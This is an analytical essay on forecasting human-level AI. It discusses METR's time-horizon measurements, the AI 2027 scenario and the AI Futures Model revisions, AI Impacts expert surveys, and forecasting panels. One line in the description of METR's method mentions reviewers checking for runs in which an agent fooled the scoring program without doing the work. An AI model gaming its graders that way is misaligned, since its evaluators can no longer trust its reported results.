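Carlsmith warned that having the hardware to run a mind doesn't mean anybody can build one. When he wrote in 2020, a $10,000 chip could do up to 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so ten of them matched his best guess for the brain. The Fugaku supercomputer, at 4 × 10¹⁷, exceeded his preferred range. By his estimates, the hardware for human-level AI already existed, but the best language model of the time, GPT-3, fell short of human level.

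A fast computer also cannot find the program by trying every possibility. There are 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) programs that are just 300 bits long, more than the number of atoms in the visible universe. The genome is twenty million times longer than those programs. Researchers need a search method that quickly shows whether they are getting closer, and training provides one. It turns compute and data into programs that nobody knows how to write by hand, but it finds only the kinds of programs that the network design, the data and the reward allow.

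The Riemann hypothesis shows how long a search can take when everything except the idea is available. Mathematicians already had paper and pencils when Riemann posed it in 1859, and for the last quarter of a century they have had a million-dollar prize as well, but nobody could have predicted a proof in 2026 from the supply of paper. Byrnes used the same example in 2025, while the problem was still open, to answer the objection that if a simple and powerful new kind of AI could exist, one of the many people looking for it would have found it by now. He pointed out that nobody would say that about a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

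Cheap compute helps with the search because it lets people test more ideas. By the estimates in the table, a laboratory with 100,000 chips could run about seven experiments a day, each using as much calculation as a brain does in thirty years, and a university could run one occasionally. Much of the progress in neural networks has come from trying things at a larger scale and seeing what works, so surplus hardware is a good reason to think researchers will find a missing idea sooner. To estimate a date, you would also need to know how many ideas are missing and how many failed experiments it takes to find each one, neither of which you can work out from a count of synapses.

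## Dates derived from trends in AI performance

Forecasters can predict a date without estimating how many ideas are missing by measuring how fast AI has been improving and assuming that it will go on improving in the same way. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that researchers will keep finding any new ideas that progress requires at the same rate as before.

Most of these forecasts rely on time horizons measured by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a given chance of success, usually 50%. Task length is the time a skilled person takes to do the task.

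### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task.
2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. A program marks the attempts, and reviewers look for runs in which the agent fooled the program without doing the work.
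3. METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at each length of task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

If p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a person, the curve is

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where α reflects how capable the agent is and β how quickly its success falls off as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β).

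When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR put its 50% horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon at 25 minutes, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). On the curve fixed by those two points, each doubling in task length multiplies GPT-5's odds of success by about 0.57, so its chance is 64% on a task of 69 minutes and 36% on one of four and a half hours. Its 99% horizon would be about half a minute. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require a great many very short tasks.

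A 50% horizon describes an agent's average success on tasks of that length, and the agent's chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long an agent can work by itself. Agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people do. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers or recent hires, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a newcomer two hours. An employee who already knew the project would often be much quicker.

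### From two seconds to a working week

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported the original result, from a study by Thomas Kwa and colleagues, that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months over six years. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gives horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025).

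Growth then sped up. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) replaced some of the tasks and enlarged the set from 170 to 228. The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024. *METR Benchmarking* records that the best model measured by spring was an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours. It also projected time horizons of a week by late 2026 and a month by mid-2027.

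AI models became able to complete week-long tasks when forecast. METR published new measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months, or increasing about tenfold each year.

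The individual figures are much less certain than the trend. In January, METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a range from 170 to 729. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose 55% under the new version of the test, and it attributed such changes mainly to the new tasks and random noise. METR later corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, and its estimate for Opus 4.5 is now about 294 minutes.

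The ranges are wide mainly because there are too few long tasks. When an agent solves nearly every task in the set, the point where its success curve crosses 50% lies beyond most of the data and depends on a handful of tasks. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Timing people on long tasks is also expensive. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that would take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, suggested in April that the chart might soon be obsolete. The November set includes much longer tasks, but METR again had to estimate how long they would take a person.

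In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested how much these weaknesses matter. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. Counting the failures raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the spread between one person's time and another's would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't affect the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task could make the doubling time wrong too. This could happen if METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, for example, but ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check.

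The Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped METR's assumption that each doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but rises steadily at shorter and longer lengths. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases in length.

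The flat region doesn't explain the recent growth, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past it in March 2025. Going from that model's 50 or 60 minutes to Astra's working week took 18 months and a little over five doublings, or about three and a half months per doubling, all in the steeper region. The finding matters more for predicting future growth, since nobody knows whether difficulty rises steeply or gently between a week and a year.

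### Turning a trend into a date

If the horizon is H₀ today and doubles every D months, then after m months it is H₀ × 2^(m/D). Setting that equal to a target and solving for m gives

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target ÷ present horizon)

A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. Mythos Preview's 16-hour horizon would have to double 3.4 times to reach a working month. That would take 14 months if each doubling takes four months, and 24 if each takes seven. Reaching a working year would take 7 doublings.

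Astra shortens the projected wait. Starting from a 40-hour week, it takes 2.1 doublings to reach a working month and 5.6 to reach a working year. The table shows how many months those doublings would take from Astra's release in September 2026.

| Doubling time | Months to a working-month horizon | Months to a working-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (models since 2024, as of January) | 6 | 16 |
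| 3.6 months (reported in November) | 7 | 20 |
| 131 days (models since 2023, as of January) | 9 | 24 |
| 7 months (the original trend) | 14 | 40 |

So month-long tasks would come between March and November 2027, and year-long tasks between early 2028 and the end of 2029.

These dates depend most on the doubling time, because it multiplies the number of doublings still needed. At 3.6 months per doubling, year-long tasks are 20 months away. If Astra's true horizon is 2.3 times lower than 40 hours, that adds only four months. Requiring 80% reliability would add about nine months, if the gap between Astra's 50% and 80% horizons is as large as GPT-5's was. Raising the target from one-year to ten-year tasks adds 12 months. Using the old seven-month doubling time adds 19 months, and would add more to any longer forecast.

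The doubling time could lengthen or shorten. *METR Time Horizons*, written after the January update, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable part of companies' spending on compute. While that share was small, a company could multiply its spending on reinforcement learning tenfold without buying many more chips. By November the slowdown hadn't shown up in METR's figures. Growth could also accelerate if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Anyone who relies on the formula is therefore implicitly making a forecast about research and spending.

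Choosing the target involves even more judgment. Nobody has shown that a system with a 2,000-hour horizon in software would match people across most kinds of thinking, or that matching them would require a horizon anywhere near that long. METR's tasks include no negotiation, teaching or management. The formula gives a date for reaching a level of software skill, and forecasters still have to argue that this level amounts to human-level AI.

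### The AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, the best-known forecast built on METR's trend. It describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. The authors presented that year as plausible, but none of them had it as their median estimate.

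The story drew on a simulation that estimated when a company would have a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the company's best programmers faster and more cheaply. One version started from METR's horizons. The authors chose a range of values for each input, such as the horizon a superhuman coder would need, the current doubling time, and how much AI would speed up research along the way. The program drew a value from each range, calculated a date, and repeated this thousands of times to estimate the probability that a superhuman coder would arrive in each year.

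In many of the runs, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes D months, the second takes 0.9D, the third 0.81D, and so on. Infinitely many doublings take only 10D months in total, so under this formula the horizon reaches infinity on a fixed date.

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and the target is 2,000 hours. The table gives the wait from three very different starting points.

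| Present horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 23 months | 18 months |
| 2.4 minutes | 62 months | 32 months |
| 0.14 seconds | 102 months | 37 months |

If each doubling takes less time than the last, an AI a million times less capable than Astra would reach the target only 19 months later than Astra would. The projected date therefore depends far more on the assumption about shrinking doubling times than on what AI can do today.

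In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, a computational physicist who writes as titotal (2025) worked through the roughly 300 lines of code. One of the main criticisms was that the accelerating curve had little justification and matched the historical record poorly. titotal accepted that 2027 might be worth considering, but objected to people basing life decisions on a toy model. *The practical value of flawed models*, a friendly response, expressed similar doubts about the curve. Its author had already set the chance of accelerating growth to about zero when trying out the code.

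Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, checked titotal's article for errors before publication. He had released an improved version of the model on June 8, 2025, but titotal thought that most of the objections still applied. The authors also replied more generally that they wanted people to be able to see and criticize their reasoning, and that they knew of no better model.

They also argued for the curve on the grounds that people don't seem to have a time horizon in METR's sense, because someone who can manage a two-year project can usually manage a four-year one. If AI is ever to match people at tasks of any length, its horizon has to become unlimited at some point, which steady doubling would never achieve. This is a good reason to expect doubling times to shorten eventually, but it doesn't show that they had begun to do so in 2025, or that 10% is the right amount. METR compared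 several curves on models released up to March 2025, including one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and found that steady doubling fitted much better.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* suggests that much of the dispute was over how closely a model must match past data before anyone should use it, and that titotal was sometimes too strict. But titotal was right to be strict about the accelerating curve, because a choice of curve needs its own justification when it affects the forecast more than the data does.

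Early results fell short of the *AI 2027* scenario. When METR measured GPT-5's 80% horizon at 25 minutes in August 2025, a commenter under tdo's post pointed out that the accelerating curve reached four hours by the end of that year. Another noted that scores on SWE-bench, a set of programming problems, were about 75%, while *AI 2027* had predicted 85% by the end of the month.

Since then, horizons have grown much faster than METR's original trend, though the scenario still seems to be ahead of them. Comparisons in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) imply that the scenario's horizons for recent models are about three times as long as estimates based on METR's data. At 3.6 months per doubling, actual progress is five or six months behind the scenario, which is a small error for a forecast that many people dismissed as science fiction.

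### The AI Futures Model and its revisions

On December 31, 2025, the project replaced the simulation. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the future into three stages: AI automates coding, then research taste, and then an intelligence explosion may follow. Research taste is skill at choosing experiments and learning from their results.

The new model's main quantity is effective compute, which counts software improvements as if they were extra chips. If a company learns to train an equally good model with half the computation, its effective compute has doubled. The AI Futures Project explained in August 2026 that the original version used METR's horizons to set how much effective compute was needed for an Automated Coder. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. As AI takes over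 more of the research, effective compute grows faster, which brings the later milestones closer. Each forecaster supplies their own ranges for the inputs, so the simulation produces a different spread of dates for each.

Headlines about the project "moving its timeline" can mislead because the milestones have changed as well as the dates. In January 2026, after some misleading news coverage, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described how their median dates had shifted gradually over the years in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The revisions since the new model came out have all been in the same direction.

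| Forecast made | Milestone | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: late 2029 |
| First-quarter update, 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Kokotajlo: 50% before 2029 |
| November 10, 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | All the forecasters: probably in 2027 |
| November 10, 2026 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

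The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved about as much as Kokotajlo's. A Superhuman AI Researcher is a later and harder milestone, reached roughly when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI beats the top human experts at virtually every task, which is well beyond human level as most people define it.

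The November revision was the largest, and it came less than three months after the one before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) say in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the biggest single reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration was due to AI.

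Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the *AI 2027* story. Even their fastest forecast from August had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November.

To get new dates, they kept the model and its inputs but discarded every simulated run that disagreed with METR's estimate. The remaining runs had a median date of February 2027 for a Superhuman AI Researcher. The date moved later when they also required the runs to match a smaller speedup, of 1.2 times, in May. They then tried several simpler methods, most of which extend a single trend. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027, and extending staff members' estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028.

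February 2027 deserves the least trust of these dates. When an outcome that a model gave less than a 4% chance seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. Suppose METR had a 60% chance of reporting a figure this high if the speedup is real, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Bayes' rule then raises the probability that the speedup is real from the model's 4% to only 20%. Filtering the runs treats the speedup as certain, so the date is based entirely on the runs that the model's makers had thought least likely.

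The forecasters are more inclined to blame the model than the measurement, and they list several ways the model may have been wrong. They may well be right, but the measurement has problems too. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence could be interpreted in more than one way. The simpler methods are a partial check at best, because several of them rely on self-reported figures or on the same recent speedup at Anthropic.

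Still, forecasters have often underestimated progress this year. In January, Ajeya Cotra of METR made forecasts for the end of 2026. Within weeks, the ones about software already felt "much too conservative", Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. After the Anthropic report, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

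The project's November dates are all based on the assumption that nobody deliberately slows down. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was slowing down (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic is delaying the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the next one.

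The project used its model to estimate that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and its researchers can still use their existing models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, called Amodei's plans a step in the right direction that didn't go far enough.

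The 14-day wait has a larger effect than the training delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the project's latest model and finds that the 14-day wait would put off superintelligence by 37 days. Unlike the training delay, the wait applies again with every new AI model.

The group's forecast of a 2 to 3 day difference can be more reliable than its main dates, which have moved by a year or more. The forecast compares two runs of a model, and most of the errors are the same in both and cancel out. The difference is small partly because of an assumption that research loses little when its biggest training run starts late, and no past delay offers a good test of that.

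### From clean tasks to ordinary work

All these dates are based on tasks that a program can score automatically, and most jobs contain few of those. METR acknowledges that its tasks come with clear instructions and success criteria, that its agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests, because the code was of poor quality or broke the project's conventions.

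How much this gap delays the dates depends on whether it is stable. METR has looked at other fields and found similar exponential growth from different starting points. If AI's horizon on ordinary work is a thirtieth of its horizon on clean tasks, and both double every 3.6 months, ordinary work is about five doublings, or a year and a half, behind. But if the horizon on ordinary work also grows more slowly, the gap keeps widening and no fixed delay will correct for it.

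Naam argues that the gap is widening, using figures that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% reliability, estimates of the same models' time horizons based on METR's data are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured on its in-house research work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The estimate for the best model available on September 1 is 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies that OpenAI's was about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

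The forecast changes a great deal if it starts from 12 minutes. A working year is then 13.3 doublings away, and the trend reaches it in September 2030 if each doubling takes 3.6 months, or in 2034 if each takes seven months.

These are among the best data anyone has on real work, but they cover only a few months at two companies. Naam discusses several objections, including that Anthropic may be far ahead and that some in-house tasks may have been impossible for anyone. People also tend to give harder work to a better assistant. If OpenAI's staff did that between June and October, their success rates would have understated how much the models improved. METR's tasks stay the same from one model to the next, which is an advantage when measuring a trend.

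Other evidence suggests that progress does carry over, but unevenly. Scores on the Remote Labor Index, where people judge the work, have risen steeply over the past year. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear acceleration on several measures, apparently starting with the reasoning models of 2024, but cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check. Companies can apply reinforcement learning directly to mathematics and code, so progress should be fastest in those fields.

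METR's November update includes some tasks that call for judgment, and the models did poorly on them. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long been skeptical of fast timelines, welcomed the new tasks and wasn't surprised by the results.

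The failure at designing tests is a particular problem for the February 2027 date. In the typical run that passed the AI Futures Project's filter, AI had the research taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. Designing tests is only one kind of research, and models may have better taste in choosing training experiments. Still, an AI with a median researcher's taste should occasionally produce a useful design. METR can't fit a doubling time to results that are all zero, so forecasters have to rely on their own judgment for this kind of work.

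## Dates derived from asking experts and forecasters

Forecasters who have no trend to extend must rely on judgment, and asking thousands of people is one way to improve on a single person's judgment. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. People usually quote the 2023 survey. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) used its responses to calculate a 50% chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

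The team wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 of them (15%) replied. A low response rate can skew the results if the people who reply have unusual views. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods explains that the team paid respondents and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI wouldn't be especially likely to take part. Researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia replied less often than average and expected human-level machines 11 years sooner than the others. A balanced sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

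### How thousands of guesses become one date

Grace and colleagues didn't ask anyone for a single date. They gave half the respondents three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and asked how many years it would take to reach each one. They gave the other half three periods (10, 20 and 40 years) and asked how likely the machines were to exist by the end of each. Then they combined the answers:

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points, giving that person's probability for every year.
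2. For each year, they averaged the probabilities on all the curves.
3. They took the year in which the average reached 50% as the median date.

Suppose that only three experts reply, and that their curves give these probabilities:

| By the end of | Optimist | Moderate | Skeptic | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 60% | 5% | 0% | 22% | 5% |
| 2040 | 90% | 20% | 2% | 37% | 20% |
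| 2050 | 97% | 50% | 5% | 51% | 50% |
| 2060 | 99% | 75% | 10% | 61% | 75% |
| 2100 | 100% | 95% | 40% | 78% | 95% |

The median date for human-level AI is about 2050 whether you combine the forecasts by taking their average or their middle value. But the chance of it arriving by 2030 is 22% with one method and 5% with the other. The median date also doesn't show that only the Moderate expects human-level AI around 2050.

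Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found the same pattern in the real answers. Averaging the probabilities gave higher values than the median for early years and lower ones for late years. He preferred the median but had very little confidence that it was an improvement. Averaging the years themselves doesn't work, because some people typed in enormous numbers. When respondents gave the number of years until an even chance of automating every occupation, the average answer was 784,000 and the median was 70.

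The two question formats also produced very different dates. Respondents who started from probabilities put a 50% chance of machines that can do every task 17 years away, in 2040. Those who started from periods put it 34 years away, in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two, and nobody knows which format gives more accurate answers.

### Every task or every occupation

Asking about occupations instead of tasks made an even bigger difference. Some respondents estimated when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible, whether or not employers adopted it.

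In all three surveys, the forecast date for machines being able to do every occupation was more than sixty years later than the date for every task, though these are nearly the same event. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later. The table takes the number of respondents in 2016 from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) and the other figures from Grace and colleagues' 2025 journal version.

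| Survey | Respondents | 50% date for every task | 50% date for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because hundreds of people answered each question in 2023 and the gap had appeared in both earlier surveys.

Grace and colleagues point out that only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science continues without major disruption, so those asked about occupations may have allowed for wars or other disasters. But the median respondent gave a 50% chance of machines doing every task within 40 years, and only a 10% chance of machines doing every occupation within 50. For disasters to explain that difference, the typical researcher would have to think there is at least an 80% chance that a disaster will hold science back, and very few AI researchers talk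 as if they believe that.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated, so they had already spent several minutes thinking about hard cases. If this changed their answers, the date for tasks is a first impression that a little thought can move by decades. The later date, for occupations, isn't necessarily better, because the hard cases people think of may be the wrong ones. Respondents most often named "Computer and Mathematical" work as likely to be among the last automated, and AI has since advanced fastest there.

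People may also interpret "every occupation" more strictly than "every task". Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent expected AI to be capable of 90% of paid human tasks in 25 years and 99% in 50, so going from 90% to 99% would take as long as reaching 90%. Someone who reads "every task" as "nearly every task" but takes "every occupation" literally could therefore give dates decades apart without contradiction. In that case the surveys measure real expectations, but the date for nearly every task is much more relevant to whether human-level AI is close.

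Respondents may have misread the questions in two other ways. They may have pictured physical work when thinking about occupations but not about tasks. The date for tasks would then be roughly a date for human-level thinking, and the date for occupations would depend on robots. Or they may have ignored the instructions and estimated when employers would actually replace everyone, which depends on laws, costs and habits as much as on AI.

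All these explanations cast doubt on quoting 2047 as the view of AI researchers. If the two questions mean the same thing, the researchers have no settled view about the date, but if they mean different things, anyone quoting the figure needs to know which meaning respondents had in mind. Adamczewski finds that people have reported the date for tasks far more widely than the date for occupations, so readers have mostly seen the earlier of two conflicting dates.

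He suggests combining the two questions and giving a range, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single year, but combining the answers doesn't explain why they differ. Another check favors the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked people how far their own area of AI had come toward human level since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same rate, the typical area would reach human level in 19 years, which is close to the 24 years given for every task and far from the 93 given for every occupation.

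The surveys are better at showing changes in opinion, because AI Impacts keeps the wording almost the same. Between 2022 and 2023, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. ChatGPT appeared between the two surveys. However respondents interpreted the questions, they clearly thought AI had become more capable than they had expected.

### The researchers' forecast for mathematics

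In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, by 2050. AI Impacts asked over 1,000 researchers again in December 2024, and Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that their median had moved back to about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI's system solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is one of the Millennium Prize problems.

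Less than two years after researchers made the forecast, it proved to be 28 years too late. The error is slightly larger than that, because AI Impacts counts a task as feasible once a top laboratory could manage it within a year if it tried. Todd made a smaller mistake of the same kind. He had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027, partly because he expected a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and coming up with new ideas.

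The other dates in the surveys aren't necessarily 28 years too late. Mathematics suits AI unusually well, and Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on employment and economic growth by now. But being an expert in AI clearly didn't help people predict how fast it would improve at mathematics, and the same people supplied the dates for human-level AI.

### Whether current approaches are enough

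The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's 2025 survey, which had 475 respondents, asked how likely it was that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI, rather than when AGI would arrive. 76% thought it was unlikely or very unlikely. Skeptics often cite this figure as evidence that human-level AI is far off.

It is weak evidence about the date, because someone can believe current approaches will fail and still expect a better one within five years.

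The meaning of "current approaches" has also shifted. If a respondent meant bigger networks trained on more text, developers have already gone well beyond that by adding large amounts of reinforcement learning, long chains of thought, tools and written memories. A skeptic can say that pre-training wasn't enough, which is true, and an enthusiast can say that the missing pieces arrived quickly. If the phrase covered all those methods, which existed in early forms by 2025, the 76% were predicting that systems like Astra and Fable 5.2 would lead to a dead end. The past year's results make that prediction look considerably weaker, though the systems' lack of lasting learning still supports it. A new survey would need to name the methods covered by the phrase.

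### Panels that keep forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly puts new questions to a panel of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events). According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote over 460,000 words explaining their answers.

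*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports forecasts about AGI collected in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labor. The median expert expected AGI in 2050, and the median superforecaster in 2047.

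Those dates are conditional. The institute asked for the probability that a majority of its panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and then for the date if that happened. The median expert put that probability at 80%, so a 50% chance by 2050 on that condition is only about a 40% chance overall. Experts gave a 75% chance by 2065 on the same condition, or about 60% overall, so their overall probability reaches 50% in roughly 2057.

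The question also depends on how the panelists will vote in the future. The institute's first survey had a worse version of this problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030. The institute reported their average answer, 23%, as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But a panelist could be certain how AI will develop and still expect 23% of colleagues to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording.

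The rules for settling a question can change the forecast date by years. A long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus requires one system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, do well on a broad exam and a set of programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. An AI that could take over every office job would satisfy the institute's definition but might not meet the Metaculus criteria because it couldn't assemble the car.

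The panel's short-term forecasts have underestimated the speed of AI progress. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the best 80% time horizon on METR's tests to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours 6 minutes before the survey closed. The same experts expected eight hours in 2030, and superforecasters expected it in 2028. Naam estimates that AI had passed eight hours by September 2026. In Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a hard programming benchmark by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the benchmark's problems soon after the survey closed.

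Superforecasters have become less cautious. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that in a 2022 tournament they gave a 50% chance of advanced AI by 2060, and a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Todd finds that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress over the past 18 months more than any other group he checked. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd says their forecasts would have done well if you had allowed six to eighteen months for what they promised in six.

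The forecast date depends at least as much on who is asked as on how skilled they are. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes an open survey in which the median date for AI better than people at every cognitive task was 2030, about twenty years before the expert panel's date for AGI. People who volunteer to forecast AI progress presumably expect more progress than most people do.

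The forecasters were about right on benchmark scores for 2025, but this does not support their early date for human-level AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that participants who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well as those who expected it later. The two groups mostly agreed about the next year's benchmarks and disagreed about what would follow from them, so their scores for one year can't show which group is right.

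### When machines might be conscious

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computers capable of subjective experience, whereas most surveys ask about competence. The median estimates were a 90% chance that such computers are possible, a 73% chance that someone will create one, about a 50% chance that this will happen before 2050, and a 4.5% chance that it will happen before 2026.

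That last deadline has passed, but there is no accepted test for consciousness, so nobody can say whether a digital mind had been created by then. The experts can't learn from their mistakes as the mathematics forecasters can. Caviola and Saad also warn that their sample may contain too many people who think digital minds are especially likely or important. Their date is similar to the institute's date for AGI but doesn't support it, because the two dates come from different people answering different questions.

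### Three forecasters who changed their minds

Individual forecasters usually explain why they revise their dates, and surveys seldom record such explanations. Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett have all changed their dates, though some of them also changed the event they were forecasting.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | July 2025 | AGI | 60% by 2040 |
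| Patel | November 2026 | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | November 2023 | AI that can do any job that could be done remotely | Median about 2063 |
| Erdil | 2025 | The same | Median about 2055 |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| Barnett | Before 2025 | Transformative AI | Median about 2047 |
| Barnett | 2025 | AI capable enough for 30% yearly economic growth | Median 2035–2040 |

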